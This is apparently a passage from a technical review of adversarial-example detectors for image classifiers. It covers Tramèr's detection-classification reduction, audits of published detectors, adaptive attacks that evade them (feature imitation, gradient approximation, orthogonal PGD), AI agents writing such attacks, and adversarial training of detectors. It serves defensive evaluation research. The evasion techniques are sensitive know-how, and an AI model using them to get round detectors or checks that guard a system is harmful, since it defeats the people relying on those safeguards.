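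$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon ,$$

so $x'$ also lies in the region where $g$ never outputs a wrong class, and its class must be $y$. The classifier $h$ gives the right answer without knowing where $x$ is.

A one-pixel image shows why the distance halves. Let the benign image be a cat at position 0 and let $\epsilon = 8$. The detector outputs "cat" up to 3, rejects everything from 4 to 8, and outputs "dog" from 9 onwards. The attacker moves the image to A, at position 4.

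```
position      0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9    10
output       cat  cat  cat  cat   -    -    -    -    -   dog  dog
search        <-------------------A------------------->
```

The detector rejects A, so the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only accepted images in that range are cats, so it returns "cat". If the attacker had moved the image to 5, the search would have run from 1 to 9 and might have found the dog at 9. The guarantee therefore stops at 4, half of $\epsilon$.

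The argument applies to each image separately, so it also holds for averages. If $g$ is robust on 90% of images at 8/255, then $h$ is robust on at least 90% at 4/255 and is at least as accurate as $g$ on benign images. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits because the result is not a valid message. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

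Known limits on classifiers carry over as well. For some tasks, researchers have proved that no classifier with high benign accuracy can be robust at distance $\epsilon$. No detector with the same benign accuracy can then be robust at $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr prints $\epsilon/2$ at this point, which does not follow from the theorem.)

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different class to any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ and the detector accepts the result with a wrong class. The classifier must then give that wrong class to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image. But the point halfway between the two images is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, and the robust classifier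 gives the right class to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the attack cannot succeed.

Tramèr states the result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two images. Such a point exists for the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms, but not always for $L_0$. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, any other image differs from at least one of them in two or more pixels, which is over half the distance.

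The new detector also rejects every benign image that lies too close to a class boundary, so its accuracy on benign images is only as high as the classifier's *robust* accuracy.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues built a practical version in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023). They started with a classifier trained to resist attack, used ten steps of PGD to search near each input for an image that it classified differently, and rejected the input if they found one. On CIFAR-10 they limited the search to about 1.4/255 so that the system would reject no more than about 5% of the benign images it classified correctly. Against a set of adaptive attacks with a budget of 8/255, the system was robust on about 57% of images, compared with 50% for a system that rejected low-confidence predictions.

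Their theory, which they prove for two classes, explains the modest gain. With a search radius of $r$, the classifier has to be robust at the larger of $r$ and $\epsilon - r$, which here is 6.6/255. Only a radius of 4/255 would give the full factor of two, but it would also reject far more benign images.

### What the reduction leaves open

Step 2 of Tramèr's construction is a search that no computer could complete. With a limit of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so there are about $10^{2931}$ images to search. Tramèr acknowledges that an efficient detector therefore does not guarantee an efficient classifier, and that efficient detection might still be the easier task.

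He doubts, though, that unlimited computation at test time would help much. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and a shortage of data seems to be the main limit on robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images and still do much worse on new ones. Gradient descent could also replace the full search. If the detector is as robust as its designer believes, any image the search finds that the detector accepts will be classified correctly, so the search can fail only by finding no such image.

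This evidence is suggestive at best. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which robust classification is possible in principle but takes too much computation to learn, and the reduction does not show that detection is also computationally hard on those tasks. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) considered attackers and defenders with limited resources. They proved that, under their definitions, detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification, but not for generative tasks, where one input can have many correct outputs.

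The October 2026 revision of that paper has a different main result. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) consider a contest in which one side has roughly the square of the other's resources. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a single attack that fools all weaker defenders or a defence that holds against all weaker attackers. They add that Tramèr's equivalence holds "if computation is disregarded" and does not apply to their setting, where attackers may submit any input. Neither version establishes whether detecting small changes to photographs takes less computation than classifying the changed photographs correctly.

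The reduction also assumes a worst-case attacker and a proper distance metric. A detector that catches only the images produced by standard attacks is not robust in Tramèr's sense, so the reduction cannot turn it into a robust classifier. The argument is therefore not a problem for designers such as Deng, whose team accepts that LiBRe fails against fully informed attackers.

Adversarial patches fall outside the theorem for another reason. If the size of a change is the size of the smallest patch that covers it, the triangle inequality fails. Two small patches in opposite corners are each a small change, but a single patch that covers both must span the whole picture.

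Finally, the definition does not penalize a detector for rejecting an altered image. Chen and colleagues object that a self-driving car that rejects a speed-limit sign may need a person to step in. They examined a method that was robust with detection on 75.5% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.4, while rejecting only 1.8% of benign images. The definition counts this method as fairly robust, even though for 99.3% of the images some change of at most 0.02 was enough to trigger a rejection.

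### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr's main use for the theorem is as a check on published results. He took 14 detectors whose papers gave enough detail and estimated the robust accuracy that each paper implied:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{share of attacks missed} - \text{error on benign images}.$$

The theorem implies that a classifier with at least this accuracy exists at half the distance. He compared its accuracy with that of the best classifier known at the time. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more accurate, usually by a wide margin.

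The list includes several methods related to those in earlier sections. Feinman's detector combines dropout uncertainty with kernel density. Ma and Liu (2019) check whether activations follow the patterns seen in benign images, both within each layer and from one layer to the next. Raghuram and colleagues combine statistical tests on several layers. The method closest to class-conditional reconstruction is a 2019 detector by Yingzhen Li and colleagues, which uses a generative model to estimate how probable an image is for each class. LiBRe, Ptolemy and the capsule networks are not among the 14. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with Roth's noise test for comparison.

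| Detector | Budget $\epsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman | $L_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Ma and Liu | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Raghuram | $L_2$, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Yingzhen Li | $L_\infty$, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Roth | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Raghuram's team ran adaptive attacks, and their figures illustrate the check. The classifier misclassified 5% of benign images, and at a false positive rate of 20% the detector missed 19% of attacks. Subtracting all three rates from 100% leaves 56%. On MNIST they allowed an $L_2$ change of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. With a change that large, an attacker can usually replace the image with a real picture of something else. No detector can flag that picture without also flagging benign images,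 so the high score must reflect a weak attack.

Most of the other papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their scores as estimates of worst-case performance. The detectors' designers could fairly object that they had never claimed this. For these papers, the audit mainly shows that the scores cannot tell us how well a detector would perform against a determined attacker.

Passing the check is also weak evidence that a detector is robust. Hosseini's mimicry attack almost completely defeated Roth's noise test, one of the two detectors that passed (the other, by Jha and colleagues, uses ImageNet). But the theory fits well where designers can prove their figures. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half that distance, 4/255.

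The same arithmetic applies to newer detectors. NeuroTrace's lowest detection rate on CIFAR-10 is 89% at a false positive rate of 1%. Subtracting the false positives and an allowance of 10% for ordinary classification errors leaves 78%. The attacks had a budget of up to 0.3. If the detection rate held against every attacker with that full budget, it would imply a classifier with 78% robust accuracy at half the budget, 0.15, or about 38/255.

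### How good robust classifiers are now

No classifier comes close to that. The usual reference is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack and records stronger attacks where they exist. In March 2021, its best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 66.6%. The leading entry, a 2024 network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, now reaches 73.7%, with 93.7% accuracy on benign images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

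*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher figure, 75.0% under AutoAttack, for a vision transformer that scored 95.8% on benign images. Another network, MeanSparse, scored 75.3%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it as the most robust on CIFAR-10. But RobustBench lowers MeanSparse's score to 73.1% because an attack adapted to the network's unusual activation functions did better than AutoAttack.

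The best robust accuracy has therefore risen by seven or eight points since Tramèr's audit, but it is still too low to support the larger claims. A classifier cannot be more robust at 13/255 than at 8/255, so current classifiers still fall short of the 80% robust accuracy that Yingzhen Li's detector implies at 13/255.

Robust classifiers are also less accurate on benign images, which is one reason to prefer a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 93.7% accuracy on these images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 21 points.

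Further gains may be limited. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), studies of larger networks and datasets suggest a ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10, partly because some of the altered images also fool people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason for the slow progress. They sampled images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to one class and found that these varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 20. The images that the network classifies as cats thus fill nearly the whole space, so any picture of a dog is close to some of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes, but even the best networks' classes had far higher dimension than real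 photographs.

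## Do the signals survive attackers who optimise against the detector?

Tramèr's reduction predicts that a strong enough attack will defeat most published detectors, but it does not provide that attack. When designers attacked their own detectors, LiBRe and BATer lost nearly all their ability to detect attacks, while other detectors kept some. When an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the detector is good or the attack was weak.

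*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the designer has completely specified the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, which sets the perturbation budget and what the attacker can access. If the designer then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again. Reusing an attack that defeated an older detector is therefore not an adequate test of a new one, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that designers commonly did this.

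### How attackers combine the two goals

Most of the adaptive tests described so far add the anomaly score to the classifier's loss and minimise

$$L(\theta, x', t) + \lambda\, s(x')$$

within the budget. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much evading the detector counts compared with reaching the target class $t$.

An attacker can also imitate a benign image. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that the network computes at some inner layer, and let $x_t$ be a benign image of another class. The attacker minimises

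$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

If the features match, so does everything the system computes from them, including the predicted class and any anomaly score. An attacker can therefore use one objective to both fool the classifier and evade the detector. This works less well against a detector that also uses the pixels or earlier layers.

Some detectors include steps without a usable gradient. Feature squeezing, for example, rounds pixel values to a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to search. The attacker can instead apply the real rounding when computing the output, then compute the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation, works only if the smooth function that replaces the real step behaves much like it.

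To attack a detector that makes random choices, such as BATer, the attacker has to average gradients over many random draws at every step of the search. Tramèr and colleagues examined one defence whose designers had instead averaged the finished images from several weak attacks, which is unlikely to produce a strong attack.

### Why a weighted sum can stall

Suppose an image has only two pixel values. Moving it in the direction $u = (2, 0)$ lowers the classifier's loss fastest, and moving it in the direction $v = (-1, 2)$ lowers the anomaly score fastest. The directions conflict, because $u \cdot v = -2$. Minimising a weighted sum of the loss and the score moves the image along $u + \lambda v$. Progress towards each goal is roughly the dot product of this step with $u$ for the loss and with $v$ for the score.

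| $\lambda$ | Step | Progress against the classifier | Progress against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (1.75, 0.5) | 3.5 | −0.75 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | (−2, 8) | −4 | 18 |

At $\lambda = 2$ the attack keeps lowering the anomaly score but makes no progress against the classifier. Only values of $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 2 help with both goals.

Suppose that a few steps later the detector's gradient is ten times as long, so $v = (-10, 20)$. The useful range of $\lambda$ becomes 0.04 to 0.2, which does not overlap with the old one, so no fixed weight works throughout this search. With $\lambda = 1$, which worked before, the step is now $(-8, 20)$ and the image moves back towards its original class.

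Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, use the term "perturbation waste" for when an attack uses its perturbation budget on a goal it has already met. The attack may make an image look even more normal when it already passes the detector but the classifier still labels it correctly, or push the classifier further towards a wrong label when the detector still flags the image.

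### Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent

Their simpler remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one goal at a time. If the classifier does not yet give the target class, the attack takes a step against the classifier. Otherwise it takes a step against the detector. It takes no steps towards a goal it has already reached, but each step may undo the previous one when the directions conflict.

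Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent also removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. When the attack is working on the classifier, it moves along

$$u_\perp = u - \frac{u \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v .$$

In the example, $u_\perp = (2, 0) + 0.4 \times (-1, 2) = (1.6, 0.8)$. Its dot product with $u$ is 3.2, so the attack makes progress against the classifier. Its dot product with $v$ is zero, so the anomaly score stays the same to a first approximation. Making $v$ ten times as long gives the same $u_\perp$, and there is no weight to tune. When the attack targets the detector, it removes the part of $v$ that lies along $u$, which leaves $(0, 2)$. The method fails if the two directions are exactly opposite, because removing the shared part leaves nothing.

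Bryniarski and colleagues tried these attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet defeated.

- The Honeypot defence, by Shawn Shan and colleagues, plants patterns in the classifier during training that strongly push it towards particular classes. Attacks tend to find these easy routes. The detector flags an image if its activations resemble those that a planted pattern produces.
- Dense-Layer Analysis, by Philip Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network to recognise adversarial images from the activations in the classifier's dense layers, where every neuron receives input from all neurons of the layer before.
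- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, by Jinyu Tian and colleagues, runs the image through a second classifier that first applies a wavelet transform, and looks for differences between the two sets of predictions. It assumes that adversarial images lie near sharply curved class boundaries, where a small shift in the boundary changes the answer.
- A detector by Jiayang Liu and colleagues borrows from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in pictures. It calculates how the difference between two neighbouring pixels predicts the next difference, since a perturbation disturbs these patterns.

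The attacker knew each system fully and targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. With a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and the detectors set to a 5% false positive rate, the better variant of the attack reached the target class undetected every time against all four. This result is the basis for the summary that the attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a detection rate of 0%.

With a smaller budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Honeypot, 99% against the steganalysis detector, 93% against the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector and 83% against Dense-Layer Analysis. The designers had reported success rates between 2% and 13%. When the threshold was set so that the detector flagged half of all benign images, attacks with the larger budget still succeeded 62% to 98% of the time.

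The steganalysis result is a little less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network. They showed that the pixel statistics are easy to manipulate, but they did not test the published detector itself. For Honeypot and Dense-Layer Analysis, they sent their images to the designers, who confirmed that the attack had worked.

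The success rate also depended on the attack variant. Against Dense-Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack 37%. A designer who tried only the orthogonal attack could have reported that the detector stops most adaptive attacks.

### Detectors that had already passed an adaptive test

By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences with some adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues took 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences and substantially weakened every one, using only known techniques. Four of the 13 included a detector of adversarial images, and another detected altered speech recordings.

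One was Roth's noise test. Tramèr and colleagues split its score into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_k - Z(x+\eta)_y\big]}_{\text{high if noise changes the answer}} + \underbrace{\big[Z(x)_y - Z(x)_k\big]}_{\text{high if the classifier is very confident}} .$$

Carlini-Wagner images lie close to a class boundary and raise the first part, while PGD images raise the second part. Roth's own adaptive attack averaged PGD over noise, which lowered the first part but left the second high. Matching the logits of a benign image controls the confidence, and this alone cut the detection rate to 17%. Averaging the same objective over noise cut it to 0%, which agrees with Hosseini's independent result.

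Yingzhen Li's generative classifier is more relevant to class-conditional reconstruction. For each class, it encodes the image, tries to rebuild it, and sums four terms into a score. Only one term, which measures how well the encoded image predicts the class label, differed much between classes. An attack on this term lowered accuracy below 5%, and the detector caught only 10% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images even though the attack didn't try to evade detection. The CIFAR-10 version takes features from an ordinary network as input instead of pixels, so the attacker could imitate the features of a benign image from another class. This succeeded every time with a budget of 8/255.

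Shengyuan Hu and colleagues designed a detector to catch the two kinds of image that standard attacks produce, those near a class boundary and those deep inside a class. It flags an image if random noise changes the output too much, which should catch the first kind, or if an attack needs too many steps to move the image into another class, which should catch the second. Hu and colleagues' own adaptive attack added up four loss terms, a combination that Tramèr and colleagues thought was almost impossible to optimise.

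Tramèr and colleagues looked for a point between the two extremes instead. They made a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$ and mixed it with the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x .$$

The attack moved $x_\alpha$ towards the original image if it was too deep inside the wrong class, and back if it was too sensitive to noise. It halved the interval each time until it found a mixture that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks. The detector's code counted steps with an unusual version of PGD that does not take the sign of the gradient, and it would probably have been stronger with the standard version.

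The fourth image detector, by Xuwang Yin and colleagues, held up better. It has a separate network for each class, trained to reject altered images of other classes. In one version, the system predicts the class whose network gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which doesn't always change the prediction. For example, if the scores are 5 for "cat", which is correct, and 3 for "dog", adding 4 to both raises the attacker's objective from 3 to 7, but the system still answers "cat".

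Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn and stopped optimising for a goal once the attack had met it. At a false positive rate of 5% and a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. For another version that uses an ordinary classifier for the prediction, it fell from 30% to 11%. More steps and restarts lowered these figures by only about one percentage point, so they are probably close to the true values.

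### How to test an attack

A designer whose attack on a detector fails can check whether the attack was capable of succeeding. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes planting adversarial images in the system and seeing whether the attack finds them.

1. Take a benign image and generate random variations of it, some well within the perturbation budget and others at its limit. Keep only those variations at the limit that the detector accepts.
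2. Keep the classifier's inner layers, but replace its last layer with a new one that has two classes. Train it to put the original and the mildly altered images in one class and the more strongly altered images in the other.
3. Run the attack on the modified system. Each image in the second class is an undetected adversarial image within the budget, so a good attack should find one.
4. Repeat this for many images, and compare the success rate with that of random guessing to check that the test is not too easy.

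An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may rarely flag anything in this new task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, which reverses the detector's decision so that the attacker must find an image the original detector would *flag*. An attack that passes both tests must be responding to the detector.

They applied the tests to 13 published defences, all of which later attacks had defeated. In 11 cases the original attack failed the tests, scoring below 95%. Three of the 13 defences were detectors. One, by Yang and colleagues, analyses activations inside the classifier. Yang and colleagues had reported 99% robust accuracy, but their attack ignored the detector and scored only 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that imitated benign features scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

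The best known attack on Honeypot defeated the detector but also fell short of a perfect score, so a stronger attack may exist. Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. The tests missed one faulty evaluation, whose designers had aimed a working attack away from the classifier's predictions instead of the correct classes. As a result, the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes.

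### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the usual method as a person writing and running attack code for a particular defence. AI agents can now write some of this code.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of published image defences, including detectors, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed budget. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

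In the March 2025 version, the best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 published defences. It got 31 of them to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients from 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13. Many of the failures therefore came from not handling the code correctly. None of the tested models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version does not contain. The agent also never found the right fix when a defence had misleading gradients.

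In the July conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and several agents together broke 37%. On the simplified defences, the rates were 79% and 87%. The overall scores combine detectors with other defences. They are also more than a year old, and agents have become much more capable since, so the current figure for published defences is probably well above 37%. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

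These results weaken the case for any detector that has faced only its designer's attack. In the March tests, an agent's attempt cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so a designer can afford many attempts with different methods. But an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence of robustness, because the agent may just have had trouble with old software.

### The results side by side

The table compares oblivious and adaptive attacks on detectors from each family. "Undetected" means the undetected rate. The measures differ between rows, so the useful comparison is within each row.

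| Detector | Signal | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiBRe | Feature variance across copies | AUROC 0.99 | AUROC 0.22 | Designers |
| BATer | Distance from usual activations | 81% caught | 0.2% caught | Designers |
| Ptolemy | Neurons outside the class path | AUROC 0.95 | Only activation copying tried | Designers |
| Capsule network, MNIST | Reconstruction error | 0% undetected | 38% undetected | Designers |
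| ViTGuard, ImageNet subset | Feature change after rebuilding | AUROC 0.99 | 6% undetected | Designers |
| Noise test | Logit changes under noise | 99.9% caught | 0–2% caught | Outsiders |
| Honeypot | Similarity to planted patterns | AUROC 0.99 | 100% undetected | Outsiders |
| Dense-Layer Analysis | Dense-layer activations | Accuracy at least 74% | 100% undetected | Outsiders |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with second classifier | AUROC at least 0.95 | 100% undetected | Outsiders |
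| Steganalysis | Neighbouring pixel differences | Under 3% undetected | 100% undetected | Outsiders |
| Yang | Inner activations | 99% robust accuracy | Under 12% robust accuracy | Outsiders |
| Yin, highest-score version | Networks trained for each class | – | 37% robust accuracy | Outsiders |

Of the detectors that outsiders attacked, only Yin's kept a substantial share of its robustness. It is also the only one of them trained on adversarial images made to fool the detector itself. The capsule network and ViTGuard did better, but in attacks by their own designers. This does not prove that those two are weak, because researchers may not publish failed attacks, and some choose detectors they expect to defeat. Still, designers' own tests have been a poor guide to how well detectors withstand attacks by outsiders.

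### Whether evasion costs the attacker more

Defenders reply that even a successful adaptive attack has to change the image more or search for longer, which is sometimes true. Dropout made the required change on CIFAR-10 five times as large, and Wang's discriminator also forced attackers to use larger changes and more steps.

The four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked gave little practical protection. The attacks always succeeded within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and succeeded at least 83% of the time within about a third of that limit. They took minutes on CIFAR-10 and hours on ImageNet with a single graphics processor. The speech detector in the 2020 study raised the median change needed from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536, an increase of about 12%.

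Extra steps are an even weaker obstacle, since better methods often reduce their number. Hu's detector runs its own attack on every image, so trying 1,000 mixtures of the original and adversarial images took minutes per image. Sometimes only a mixture with $\alpha$ below 0.0001 worked. A search over 1,000 evenly spaced values would miss it, but repeated halving reaches that range in 14 steps.

A designer who makes this reply should measure the smallest change to an image that fools the classifier alone and the smallest that fools the whole system. The difference protects users only if it makes the attack noticeable or puts it beyond the attacker's resources.

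### What a convincing evaluation would include

The most informative result would be a curve of the undetected rate against the perturbation budget, at a stated false positive rate. The curve should reach 100% at a large enough budget, because the attacker can then replace the image with a benign one of another class. If it levels off below 100%, as it did in Ptolemy's own test, the attack is flawed.

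The evaluation should also combine attacks image by image, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. If one attack succeeds on half the images and another on the other half, robustness measured against either attack alone is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. The attacks should include feature imitation, selective and orthogonal steps, and at least one method that does not use gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for testing classifiers, automates part of this evaluation by screening for misleading gradients and measuring robustness under several norms.

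Each attack on the detector should pass the regular and inverted tests, and outsiders should get the code and a chance to attack the final version. The designer can then check the result with Tramèr's arithmetic.

Such an evaluation can show that a detector fails, because one reliable attack is enough. Only a proof that covers every image within the budget can show that a detector is robust, since a better attack may appear later.

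## Can training or proof make a detector withstand such attackers?

Training a detector on images made to fool it, as with Yin's detector, prepares it only for attacks that the designer manages to produce. Certified detection proves, for a given image, that no attack within a set limit can succeed. So far the proofs cover only some images, and the methods that provide them greatly reduce accuracy on benign images.

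### Training as a game

In adversarial training, the detector faces an attacker who adapts to it throughout. Let $L_C$ be the classifier's loss and $L_\phi$ the loss of a detector with parameters $\phi$, which is high when the detector accepts an altered image as benign. The designer tries to solve

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(L_C(x+\delta,\,y) + L_\phi(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

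In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that best fools both models. The designer then adjusts $\phi$ so that the detector flags the result, and the attacker starts again on the updated detector. Training must also include benign images, because otherwise the detector could succeed by flagging everything.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so designers approximate it with an attack such as PGD. If that attack is weak, the detector learns to recognise only the images it produces, and will look robust when the designer tests it with the same attack.

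### RADAR

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) trains only the detector in this way. The method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged, so accuracy on benign images falls only where the detector raises a false alarm. The detector is a second, standard image network that labels each image as benign or adversarial.

They first trained it on ordinary PGD images for 20 passes through the data. Its AUROC was 1.00 on new PGD images, but the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues lowered the average to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and to almost zero on SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained it for another 20 passes on equal numbers of benign images and images from the orthogonal attack, which they ran against the current detector for 100 steps with a budget of 16/255.

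The average AUROC under the orthogonal attack rose to 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on the other two datasets. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 1% on CIFAR-10 and from 98% to zero on the others. The selective attack, which was not used in training, was hardly more successful. The detectors also kept an AUROC of 0.99 or more in most tests where the attacker targeted a different classifier from the one used in training.

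However, the attacks became less successful as the budget grew. Success rates reached 17% at some smaller budgets but were close to zero at 16/255. A larger budget includes every image that a smaller one allows, so a good attack cannot do worse with the larger one. These attacks must have missed images that would have fooled both models. Their step size of 0.03 may be one reason, since it is nearly half the 16/255 budget and leaves little room for fine adjustments.

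Tramèr's arithmetic also suggests that the detector was tested against a weak attack. On CIFAR-10, subtracting 5% for false positives, up to 2% for undetected attacks and about 7% for ordinary classification errors leaves 86% robust accuracy. If that accuracy held against every attacker at 16/255, it would imply a classifier with 86% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the best known classifier reaches only 73.7%.

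Lapid and colleagues observed that the attacker's loss levelled off after a few steps at a much higher value than before, and took this as a sign of resilience. But the loss can also level off at a high value because the attacker's search has got stuck. The planted-image test of Zimmermann and colleagues could help to determine which explanation is right.

### Signature-guided training

In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far published a more modest and more believable result in *Learning to Verify*. They keep the original classifier and train a second network, the verifier, to check the classifier's answers. During training, an activation signature describes how the classifier's neurons normally respond to each class.

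1. Record the activations in the classifier's late layers for benign images and for adversarial images that reached their target class.
2. For each class $c$, choose up to 256 activations that best separate real members of the class from adversarial images aimed at it. Their medians $\mu_{cj}$ and typical spreads $\rho_{cj}$ on benign images form the signature.
3. Copy the classifier. The copy becomes the verifier, and only the copy changes from here on.
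4. Alter each training image so that the classifier assigns it to a chosen wrong class $r$, the verifier loses the true class $y$, and the activations resemble the signature of $r$.
5. Train the verifier to give the altered image its *original* class, while keeping its outputs on benign images close to the classifier's.

The distance between an image and a signature is

$$d_c(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} h\!\left(\frac{a_j(x)-\mu_{cj}}{\rho_{cj}}\right),$$

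where $a_j$ is the $j$-th chosen activation, $K$ is their number, and $h$ grows quadratically for small deviations and linearly for large ones, which limits the effect of a few extreme neurons. The search in step 4 minimises

$$L(\theta_f, x', r) - L(\theta_g, x', y) + 0.05\,G(x', r),$$

with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps. Here $\theta_f$ and $\theta_g$ are the parameters of the classifier and the verifier. The penalty $G$ is small when the image's distance from the signature of $r$, both in itself and relative to the other signatures, is typical of benign images of that class.

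The finished detector does not use the signatures at all. It runs the image through both networks and computes

$$s(x) = 1 - p_g\big(C(x) \mid x\big),$$

where $p_g$ is the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose. A separate threshold for each predicted class keeps the false positive rate near 5%.

The table shows averages over three training runs. The bypass rate is the share of successful targeted attacks that the detector accepted. Since at least 96% of attempts reached their target, the bypass rate is close to the undetected rate. The PGD attacker knew about the verifier and took 80 steps with a budget of 8/255. The Carlini-Wagner-style attack had an $L_2$ budget of 3.0.

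| Images | AUROC, PGD | Bypass, PGD | AUROC, $L_2$ attack | Bypass, $L_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 57% | 0.65 | 96% |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 57% | 0.72 | 95% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 51% | 0.88 | 38% |

Two attacks not used in the verifier's training, a self-tuning version of PGD and one that starts from AutoAttack's images, bypassed it at almost the same rates as PGD. This is mildly reassuring, though all three attacks follow gradients within the same budget. Attacks aimed at four simpler detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, bypassed them 97% to 100% of the time.

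Image size probably explains why the $L_2$ results look erratic. Changing every value of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of only 1.7, so a budget of 3.0 allows much larger changes than those the verifier was trained on. The same change to an STL-10 image at its original size of 96 by 96 pixels gives a distance of 5.2, so a budget of 3.0 is comparatively small for those images.

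In a single-run ablation on CIFAR-10, removing the adaptive training lowered the AUROC under PGD from 81.66% to 0.98% (0.0098 on the usual 0–1 scale) and raised the bypass rate from 53.80% to 99.80%. Without this training, the attacker could make almost every adversarial image look more normal than a benign one. The trained detector usually ranked the two correctly, but more than half the attacks still passed. Both measures are needed because the AUROC alone makes the detector look better than it is, and the final bypass rate alone doesn't show how much the training helped.

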